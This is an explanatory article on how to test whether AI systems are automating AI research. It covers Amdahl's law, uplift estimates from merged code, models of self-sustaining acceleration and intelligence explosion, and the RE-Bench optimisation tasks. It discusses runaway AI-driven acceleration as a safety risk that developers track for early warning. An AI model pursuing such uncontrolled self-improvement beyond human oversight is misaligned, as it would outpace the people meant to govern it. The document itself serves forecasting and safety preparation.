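# Testing for the Automation of AI Research: Which Signals Matter and How to Design the Tests

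## What AI research consists of, and what automating it would mean

AI research, short for AI research and development, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI models more capable. It involves ideas, code, experiments, data and training runs, which are long computations that adjust a model's internal numbers to fit the data. The leading companies already use their own best models for part of this work, often before releasing them to the public, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). If AI systems did most of this work, each generation could help build the next, and progress could speed up sharply within months.

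In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a person would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Tests for the early stages of such a change are much newer. They are needed because the change would happen inside a handful of companies, perhaps with few outward signs until the resulting systems went into use.

### The work behind a frontier model

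Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly divide research between scientists and engineers, though the two jobs overlap. Scientists choose questions, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, speed up programs and build datasets. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes this work in more detail, based on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in the field.

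A project begins with a hypothesis. Researchers decide which problem matters and where there is room for improvement, then plan what to change, what to compare it with, and what to run first. They write a prototype, the simplest code that can test the idea. If the idea looks promising, engineers rework the prototype to run efficiently at large scale. Debugging continues throughout; one interviewee expected about five rounds for a fairly complex method. Experiments also compete for computing power, and one interviewee painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs to manage this. During a large run, somebody checks the logs for hardware faults and signs that training has gone wrong. The researchers then work out whether the results support the hypothesis. A bug or an odd result often starts a smaller cycle of hypothesis and experiment within the larger one.

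Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed that the early choice of what to work on is extremely important, yet this choice seems to take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and slow. An AI system could therefore do most of the work hours in a project without making the decisions that its success depends on. The share of AI research that AI does also depends on what counts as AI research. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips where this improves AI, while Owen leaves chip design out, so the same tools could yield two different figures.

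### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen's interviewees disagreed about how far AI would get in the following five years, but they agreed that it would automate coding and debugging before forming hypotheses and interpreting results. Two of the eight expected agents (language models that run in a loop with tools, so they can write code, run it and act on the results) to implement experiments from a plain-language description within that time. Based on how they said they spent their time, this could cover half of their work or more. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected modest help, and one of them called a gain of 20 to 50% optimistic.

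The obstacles they named were reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. Four of them worried about reliability because, if a person has to inspect everything an agent produces, the inspection can cancel out the benefit. One described a worse case, in which an agent tries a method and reports failure, and the researcher cannot tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

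Two years later, the optimists look more accurate than the others about what agents can attempt. In September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Reliability has lagged behind. In a November report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These estimates match Owen's 2024 sorting rather well, since he put monitoring among the easier tasks, and organising large runs and engineering large-scale systems among the uncertain ones.

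Analysis fits less well. Owen's interviewees placed it among the hardest tasks, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives a 58% success rate for analytical assignments, from the same OpenAI report. "Analysis" may cover drawing charts as well as judging what they mean. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI cautioned that changes in this choice could explain part of the year's improvement, as the news site Infobae noted in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026).

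So far, people have come up with most of the ideas in AI research. According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers who work on pretraining, the first large stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

### Assistance, automation, uplift and acceleration

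Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new learning-rate schedule (the rule that sets how strongly a model adjusts at each step of training) lets a model reach the same quality with less computing power. Without AI, she needs ten days: two to plan, five to write and debug the code, one to look after the runs and two to interpret the results.

Suppose the researcher now has a coding assistant. She describes each piece of code she wants, then reads and corrects what it writes. The coding takes three days instead of five, so the study takes eight days instead of ten. In this arrangement, called *assistance*, AI does parts of the work while a person chooses the tasks, steers and checks. The factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's output, compared with working without them, is called *uplift*. Her uplift on this study is 10/8, or 1.25.

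With a good enough agent, she could instead write one paragraph about the schedule and move on to other work. The agent would plan the comparison, write and debug the code, launch the runs, interpret the results and return a report that needs no corrections. This is *automation*, which means that AI completes the work without a person's help. The share automated is the fraction of research work done this way. If her laboratory ran a hundred studies of equal size and agents completed thirty of them alone, the share would be 30%. She still chose the question, though, which is also research work, so counting it would lower the share.

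*Acceleration* is the factor by which AI progress in a field or company, rather than the work of an individual researcher, is faster than in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. If a laboratory's models improve as much in six months as they used to in twelve, the acceleration is two, whether the cause is agents or a large purchase of chips. A big uplift in coding may produce no acceleration if the experiments, once coded, have to wait for computing power. OpenAI expressed a similar reservation about its September figures, which showed its researchers writing code faster and running more experiments. It said that research has many potential bottlenecks and that the overall pace would probably not increase as much. Any calculation of the acceleration from automating a given share of research depends heavily on such bottlenecks.

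Published work does not always distinguish these terms. Toner and colleagues apply "automation" to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, because real workflows mix helping researchers with replacing them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes degrees of automation, from AI that only generates hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. This broad usage is convenient in a survey of the field, but in a test it hides whether the work still needed a person, which is the fact that matters most.

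### The feedback loop and its extreme outcome

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a paper whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes the loop in two steps. AI systems that can do research add to the effective workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. Software makes the loop fast because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

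Once AI systems match human experts at roughly today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computing power could, by one estimate, sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Older technologies also had feedback loops (better chips ran better tools for designing chips), but people did most of the work in each round. In AI research, AI systems would take over a growing share of that work, so each advance in software would speed up more of the process that produces the next.

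In the extreme outcome, AI systems do most AI research work without people, and within months AI progress becomes several times faster than it was. The most extreme version is what Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances happen in months or less. Two years of advances in four months, for instance, would be a sixfold acceleration. Automation and acceleration need not arrive together. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised a risk report by Anthropic partly because its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

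Several frictions work against the loop. Easy discoveries run out, so each further step takes more work. Experiments need computing power and data, whose supply does not grow just because the number of researchers does. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. Some processes take time, above all training runs, which can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude from preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome all of these frictions. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on slow processes. They judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

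### Explosion or plateau

At CSET's workshop, the participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress and a plateau, with AI still short of human performance in at least some key areas. Toner and colleagues found that the two camps easily talked past each other because they had different conceptions of research.

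In the explosive model, AI starts by doing a small share of the work and raising productivity by perhaps 20%. Better models then take on harder tasks, the gain grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, and bottlenecks are resolved soon after they appear. A "fizzle" begins the same way, but the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off even as automation increases. Early records of AI use would look similar in both cases.

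Other participants applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up some parts of a system brings diminishing gains because the remaining parts limit the overall speed. On this view, if AI writes the code and runs the experiments but cannot devise a research programme or operate a data centre, progress stays manageable and people stay closely involved. In another model, the "expanding pie", research keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may then be very rapid while people remain central to it.

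Toner and colleagues warn that better data may not decide between these views, because each camp has assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence. Their example from 2025 is the trouble that models had with a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software tools around the model and expects the problem to be fixed quickly. The camps also disagree about what it means when the share of tasks that AI can do goes up. One side sees the start of a compounding process. The other replies that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and check, so quick gains on them only bring AI to the next obstacle sooner. A lack of visible bottlenecks doesn't settle the question either, because bottlenecks may exist that have not yet slowed progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of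 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty within one company, reporting that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely explosive scenarios are, but they broadly agreed that such scenarios are possible and justify preparation now. They also differed on how quickly the effects would reach the outside world. Large effects could follow almost immediately if systems that automate AI research can learn other fields from little data, but governments would have some time to respond if those systems need masses of new data or slow trial and error in the physical world.

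### What an early-warning test is for

An early-warning test is meant to give a positive result early enough for people to act before automation reaches a dangerous level. Several developers have already named automated AI research in their safety policies as a trigger for stronger safeguards, which take time to put in place.

The main advantage of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, is that they provide early evidence. A model has an ability before a company reorganises its work around it, so Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as leading indicators and records of AI use inside companies as trailing ones. But benchmarks are less realistic, and they cover the most important research tasks poorly. Toner and colleagues order research tasks from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and in January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels.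 Full automation requires AI to handle those levels, yet data on them may appear only shortly before it happens. As a partial remedy, they suggest tracking how fast AI advances through the lower levels.

A productivity study compares people who work with AI tools to people who work without them, so it measures how much the tools help. A test for full automation leaves the person out and measures whether an agent can finish research work alone. Agents may become able to do this while productivity studies still show only a small benefit, because in those studies the work has to go through a person.

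When Owen asked his eight interviewees for ideas on measurement, five proposed studies of researchers' productivity with AI tools, and the two who expected the most automation wanted tests of agents. He also showed them two sample tasks for agents. The first was to replace a component of an existing model with a more efficient variant, retrain it and report the results, and the second was to find a timing bug in GPU code. Six of the eight said that agents able to do such work would automate a significant part of AI research, although most of the six did not expect such agents soon. One of the two pessimists said his ceiling of 20 to 50% applied to AI as a co-pilot, and he thought that AI as a substitute for labour could bring a sudden and much larger change. Owen suggested using productivity measurements for assistive tools alongside capability tests for autonomous agents.

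## How the share of work automated affects the speed of progress

The researcher who tested a learning-rate schedule spent five of her ten days writing and debugging code. Suppose an agent does this coding a hundred times faster and needs no help from her. Those five days shrink to 24 minutes (counting eight-hour days), but the five days she spends planning, monitoring the runs and interpreting the results don't change. The whole study then takes 5.05 days, which is about twice as fast.

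The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let f be the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time people would have needed for it, and let s be the number of times faster that AI does it. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the part left with people takes 1 − f and the automated part takes f/s. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

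This is the exact form of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl published in 1967 for programs that run on several processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work, with agents in place of processors. However fast the agents become, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). With s = 100, the results for the ten-day study are as follows.

| Share automated (f) | Time left with people | Length of the study | Speed-up (S) | Ceiling, 1/(1 − f) |
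|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 days | 5.05 days | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 day | 1.09 days | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 48 minutes | 1.6 hours | 50 | 100 |

If AI takes over another ten percentage points of the work every year, research goes twice as fast after five years, nearly five times as fast after eight, about nine times after nine, and a hundred times after ten. A plot of f would be a straight line throughout and would not show this acceleration, because the speed depends on how much work remains with people. A rise from 98% to 99% halves that remainder and doubles the ceiling on speed, just as the rise from 0% to 50% did.

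The agents' speed also matters much more when most of the work is automated. If people still do half the work, increasing the agents' speed from 10 to 100 times a person's raises S only from 1.8 to 2.0. At 99% automation, the same improvement raises S from 9 to 50.

Two kinds of work are easy to misclassify when calculating f. The first is checking. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that human code review became a new bottleneck once its staff began to produce more code with AI. The hours people spend on that review count toward 1 − f, even if an agent wrote every line. The second is work that nobody would have done without AI. Anthropic gives the example of over 800 bug fixes that its model Claude delivered in April 2026, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Such work can be valuable, but it can also inflate f. If agents add ninety days'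 worth of optional analyses to a ten-day study that the researcher still does herself, AI does 90% of the total work, but the study still takes ten days.

### When tasks can stand in for one another

The formula holds only if research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. A researcher may instead make up for a scarce kind of work with a plentiful one, for example by running twenty cheap experiments when she has no time to think hard about which one to run. Economists measure how easily one good can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero for goods that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes, and very large for goods that easily replace each other, such as butter and margarine. Goods are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case plenty of one raises the value of the other.

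Small changes in σ have large effects. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, with a baseline of σ = 0.61. In this model, the ceiling on research output with unlimited AI labour is 1/(1 − f) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). With σ = 0 this is Amdahl's ceiling, so 90% automation allows a tenfold speed-up. With σ = 0.61, it allows a speed-up of about 370 times. A laboratory would need an enormous amount of AI labour to get near that figure, but Amdahl's law is still at the low end of the range.

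In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa chose that end deliberately. He guessed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research by January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2. He called his parameters educated guesses, based on other models and asking around.

### Computing power as a second input

Even if labour became fifty times more productive, researchers would still need chips to run their experiments. A common simplification is that progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard economic formula for σ = 1, with equal weight on both inputs. If the supply of chips stays the same, multiplying labour by nine only triples progress. The table below applies this rule to the earlier cases, along with two other equally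 weighted versions, one in which labour and computing power are complements and one in which they are substitutes.

| Share automated | Speed-up of labour | Progress if complements (σ = 0.5) | Progress under the square-root rule (σ = 1) | Progress if substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 50 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 16 |

The three assumptions give almost the same answer at 50% automation but differ by a factor of eight at 99%, so it is hard to tell from measurements taken near 50% which assumption is right. If the inputs are complements with σ = 0.5, fixed computing power limits the gain to a factor of two. The last tasks to be automated then add almost nothing, whereas they matter most if the inputs are substitutes.

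Direct evidence on which assumption is right is weak. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version implied that labour and computing power are substitutes, and the other that they are needed in fixed proportions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They suggest that laboratories could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

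Forecasters choose their own weights for labour and computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, close to the square-root rule. Under these weights, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Kwa's model for METR gives labour a much smaller weight, at most 0.35, so a ninefold gain in labour speeds up progress by a factor of 2.2 or less. The weights differ partly because Greenblatt's applies to researchers who all work faster, while Kwa's applies to additional researchers working side by side, who partly duplicate each other's efforts.

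Greenblatt estimated that AI had raised labour productivity at Anthropic by a factor of 1.6. From this, Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast if computing power stayed fixed. In fact, computing power is tripling every year, and with an exponent of 0.45 that alone multiplies the effective input to research by 1.6 annually.

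### Inferring uplift from merged code

In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate researchers' uplift at Anthropic from one published number. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they did before coding agents. The company warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Kwa asked how much more research Anthropic's engineers and scientists would be producing if the extra code were as good as the old.

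Kwa treated a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas combination of code and everything else (thinking, writing, running experiments, talking to colleagues). If coding used to take a share β of her time, and she now produces M times as much code with no change in the rest, her output is multiplied by M to the power β. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median answer when he asked people. With 8 times as much code, her output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or 2.83, so the uplift is above 2 even with no help on any other task.

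Since nobody knows how well code can substitute for other research work, he repeated the calculation for different values of σ and found that the uplift changed little. If σ = 0.5, code and other work are complements, so researchers shift their time from coding to the work that limits their progress. Producing eight times the code would then require AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and the time this frees brings their uplift to 2.75. If σ = 3, they spend nearly all their time coding, so AI only needs to make each hour of coding 4.2 times as productive, and the uplift is 3.07. When Kwa assumed that AI helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code, the range fell to 2.33–2.66.

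His calculation also bears on Amdahl's law. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each took up half of researchers' time, then instant coding would double the amount of research. Researchers would need only twice as much code, not eight times as much. So either the proportions are flexible or much of the new code contributes little.

Critics can deny that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. If Anthropic's code has grown more verbose by the same factor, true output rose by a factor of 4.4, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Some of the code may also be unimportant. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents work and a complete redo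 of a project's statistics for a single check. He also assumed that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, but people may write more code simply because it has become fun. For reasons like these, METR (2026) asked technical workers about the value of what AI adds separately from its speed.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to concluding so much from a single metric. He argues that if the code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen by a factor closer to 2.5. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, which happens to equal Greenblatt's estimate. The share of time spent on coding is just as open to dispute, and Kwa says he is very unsure of it. In Kwa's basic formula, the uplift is below 2 if coding took less than a third of a researcher's time.

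Correcting other errors would raise the estimate. If AI made the rest of the work just 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and considers a figure below 2 unlikely. That seems too confident, because a modest correction for verbosity alone removes most of the margin above 2. His demonstration of robustness also covers less than it appears to, since it addresses the choice of σ but not the quality of the code.

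An uplift of this size would still fit Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress. With Greenblatt's exponents, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast produce progress 1.77 times as fast. On these numbers, a company that set its warning threshold at a doubling of overall progress would not reach it until its researchers' uplift was about 3.5. Kwa estimates that this basically requires more than 90% of coding to be automated.

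### When the gains would sustain themselves

A one-time gain from AI speeds up research, but the effect fades as the easy discoveries run out. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when AI would be enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

The loop they study runs through algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort, which finds better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. For the loop to sustain acceleration, the product of three elasticities must exceed 1:

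(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that each roughly triples every year, so the return is 1. To estimate how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. Across past models, a doubling of training compute went with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. With a return of 1, a 4.5-point gain must at least double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or about 15% more research effort per point.

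There is almost no direct evidence on whether AI achieves this, so they make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at that time did not clearly show any uplift on engineering. Anthropic's staff later estimated their own uplift from a newer model at about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% needed. At 15% per point, research effort would have grown roughly tenfold.

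The 9% is probably too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calls a true fourfold speed-up of staff very unlikely, and labour is only one part of research effort. But an average over 16 points would hide any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to increase as models improve. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that they appear to be strengthening and could become strong enough in the near future.

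The 15% threshold is no more certain, because it relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold annual growth when every stage of training is included. Using that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the same 9% would be above it. Correcting the estimate of research effort would raise the threshold again, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a short summary of the work, METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft, so the verdict of "not yet" is equally tentative.

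A loop that crosses the threshold can fall back below it. AI is likely to improve some of the many algorithms used to train a model much more than others. If the total compute is the sum of what two necessary steps use, and AI reduces only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the total, as in Amdahl's law. Some programs are also close to their limits. One that already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt and expect the largest gains where checking the output takes few resources.

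Tadepalli splits this condition into the share of research tasks that AI can do and its efficiency, meaning how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Automating more tasks is not enough, because the same chips must then serve more of them. AI researchers must also need less computing power to run, so that their number grows. He estimates from recent trends a return of 3.45 on the share of tasks and 1.07 on efficiency, and both must stay above 1. In simulations that vary the inputs across the published range, both exceed 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a probability, and his model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. The more useful finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, although most public measurements concern which tasks AI can do.

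### What a test has to measure

A test for automation should count only the tasks an agent completes without help, because any hour a person spends steering the agent or repairing its work belongs to 1 − f, the share of work not automated. Uplift is a poor substitute because, as Kwa's note shows, inferring faster research from more code requires many disputed assumptions. Testers should also record how much computing power each completed task used, since Tadepalli's result depends on it.

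The test should include the tasks that people are most likely to keep doing. Anthropic's examples are choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognising a dead end. Test designers tend to avoid such tasks because they are slow and hard to score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a research engineering benchmark on which agents did better than people at two-hour tasks and worse at eight-hour ones. It adds that such results leave out the ambiguous goals of real research and the long wait to learn whether an improvement works. Suppose easily checked tasks make up 80% of research time, and an agent can do all of them but nothing else. It would score 100% on a benchmark made only of those tasks, but research would go less than five times as fast because people would still have to do the rest.

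Anthropic suggests that setting the direction may be only a single-digit percentage of the work. The exact share still matters a great deal, because the maximum speedup is about 11 times if people keep 9% of the work and 100 times if they keep 1%.

Finally, a test must be able to measure ability beyond that of current agents. It has to distinguish an agent that can do 90% of the work from one that can do 99%, and on a set of twenty tasks these differ by about two failures. Faulty tasks make this harder. Anthropic notes that the highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100% because some questions have errors or no solution. If 5% of the tasks are faulty, an agent that passes all the others might be able to do 95% of the work or all of it. With s = 100, the speed-up is 17 in the first case and 100 in the second. Testers therefore need many carefully checked tasks, including some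 well beyond the best current agents. They also need tasks of moderate difficulty, because under the square-root rule progress is already three times as fast when people still do a tenth of the work.

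## Optimisation tasks scored against human experts

In an optimisation task, an agent and a human expert each start with a working program and try to improve a measure of its performance, such as running time. Both get the same machine, starting code and instructions, and a script scores both results. Nobody knows the best possible result in advance, so the scale has no fixed maximum, which makes it easier to tell very strong agents apart.

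The main test of this kind is METR's *RE-Bench* (Research Engineering Benchmark), which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues released in November 2024 and presented the following year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They wanted tasks that resemble the work of engineers at a frontier AI developer. Most experts had to be able to make progress within eight hours, so that there would be human results to compare with the agents' results. The highest achievable score had to be hard to reach, so the test would remain useful as agents improved. METR keeps its own solutions in password-protected files and asks users not to publish them, to keep them out of models' training data.

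### The seven environments

METR calls each task an environment because it includes a machine, files and a scoring program as well as instructions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview with METR's Neev Parikh, lists three kinds of goal for these tasks: a shorter running time, a lower loss (a measure of a model's errors, for instance in predicting text) and a higher win rate.

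| Environment | What the agent or expert has to improve | Kind of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | The speed of a script that fine-tunes a language model | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | The speed of a small program that runs on a GPU | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | The predictions of a model with a scrambled table of word representations | Loss |
| Scaling Law Experiment | A forecast of the best settings for a large training run | Loss |
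| Restricted Architecture MLM | A language model built without division or exponentials | Loss |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | The answers of a small, old model trained to act as a chatbot | Win rate |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontests | The share of programming problems that GPT-3.5 solves | Win rate |

Optimize LLM Foundry starts with a script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. The task is to make the script faster without changing what it does. An engineer would run it, find the slowest steps, change one of them (for example, by loading the next batch of data while the GPUs are still processing the previous one) and time it again. An agent can tell clearly within minutes whether a change worked, so it can make progress by trying many changes.

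The Scaling Law Experiment is closer to science. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power for a training run can use it on a larger model or on more training steps. The agent has to find the best balance between the two, but its trial runs can be at most a fiftieth of the size of the final one, so it has to find a pattern in the small runs and extend it. It never sees its score, so it also has to decide whether its evidence is good enough.

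### From raw results to a common score

Seconds, losses and win rates have different units, so Wijk and colleagues convert every result to a common scale. The starting code scores 0, and a strong reference solution, written by a person, scores 1. If y is the result of an attempt, the normalised score is

(y − y_start) / (y_reference − y_start)

For running times, y is the logarithm of the time, so each halving of the time adds the same amount to the score. Suppose the starting script takes 400 seconds and the reference solution takes 100, which is two halvings. An attempt that takes 200 seconds halves the time once and scores 0.5, and one that takes 50 seconds halves it three times and scores 1.5. If y were the time in seconds, these attempts would score 0.67 and 1.17, and even a script that took no time could score only 1.33, which would leave little room to reward results far beyond the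 reference.

METR's human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The expert scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution, which scores 1, in 24%. The tasks were therefore feasible in a working day but not easy, and a score of 1 is above typical expert performance. Each environment had only about ten attempts, so the human average on any single task is a rough estimate.

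### Why the number of attempts matters

An eight-hour attempt suits a person, but an agent may make most of its progress in the first hour and then get stuck. Wijk and colleagues therefore compared people and agents at equal total time and let each side divide that time into several attempts, counting only the best (*best-of-k*, where k is the number of attempts). With 32 hours per environment, people get four eight-hour attempts, while an agent might get sixteen two-hour attempts.

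An agent can make up for a low success rate by making many short attempts. Suppose, as a simplification, that attempts are independent and that a person has a 24% chance of matching the reference in eight hours. In 32 hours the person can make four attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.76⁴, or 67%. An agent that makes sixteen two-hour attempts in the same time needs a success rate of less than 7% per attempt to reach 67%. If the agent also had to work in eight-hour blocks and did no better in eight hours than in two, its chance would be only about 24%.

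In 2024, whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the total time they had. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents, which ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. One agent wrote a faster GPU kernel than any expert did. A person may need much of the first two hours just to understand the code, but people gained more from each additional hour.

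Best-of-k is a reasonable comparison when the score is visible, because a company could run an agent sixteen times and keep the fastest program. It suits people less well because the 32-hour human result is the best of several people's separate days of work, whereas one expert who spent four days on the same problem might learn enough to do better. The comparison may therefore understate the human advantage on long projects. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements also inflates the score, unless the testers measure the winning solution again.

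### What later models scored

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how a developer uses RE-Bench in a safety decision. The company left out the two environments that need internet access and collected 24 two-hour runs on each of the other five. It estimated what the model would achieve in 32 hours by repeatedly drawing 16 of those runs at random and keeping the best score in each draw. For the Scaling Law Experiment it used the average score, because the agent cannot see its scores in that environment and so cannot choose its best run.

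Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two RE-Bench tasks, Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same as them on the other three. Its overall score was still well below Google DeepMind's alert threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that the model could not yet fully automate, at a comparable cost, the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities. It reasoned that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress meaningfully. A high score would not show that a model can speed up progress, because the model could do well on this narrow part and still fail at the rest.

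Models soon reached high scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives success rates from METR's later runs on the seven environments, with each run counted as a pass or a fail. o1-preview succeeded 1% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 35%, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. Newer models did not always score higher, since GPT-5.3-Codex came out after GPT-5 but passed only 25% of the time. Small differences mean little with so few environments, but the rise from 1% to 97% is far too large to be noise.

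These rates are not comparable with the normalised scores from 2024. A run that improves the code considerably but misses the pass mark counts as zero, so o1-preview could be among the best agents in 2024 and still almost never pass. Pass-or-fail scoring also creates a ceiling that the original scale did not have. Because Opus 4.6 already scores 97%, a better model could barely exceed its pass rate, although the newer model's running times and losses might still show the improvement.

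### A fifty-fold gain on one task

Anthropic runs one such task each time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. It now describes Claude as superhuman at this part of research.

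The gap looks smaller when counted in doublings, as RE-Bench would count it. The researcher doubles the speed twice, Opus 4 about 1.6 times and Mythos Preview about 5.7 times. If the researcher's result were the reference solution, Opus 4 would score 0.8 and Mythos Preview 2.85. Mythos Preview still has a large lead, and because the task has stayed the same, the change from one model to the next is good evidence of progress. The comparison with people is weaker evidence because Anthropic gives the researcher's hours but not Claude's hours or costs. The factor of 4 is also only what a person achieves in a working day, and nothing suggests that she could not go further with more time.

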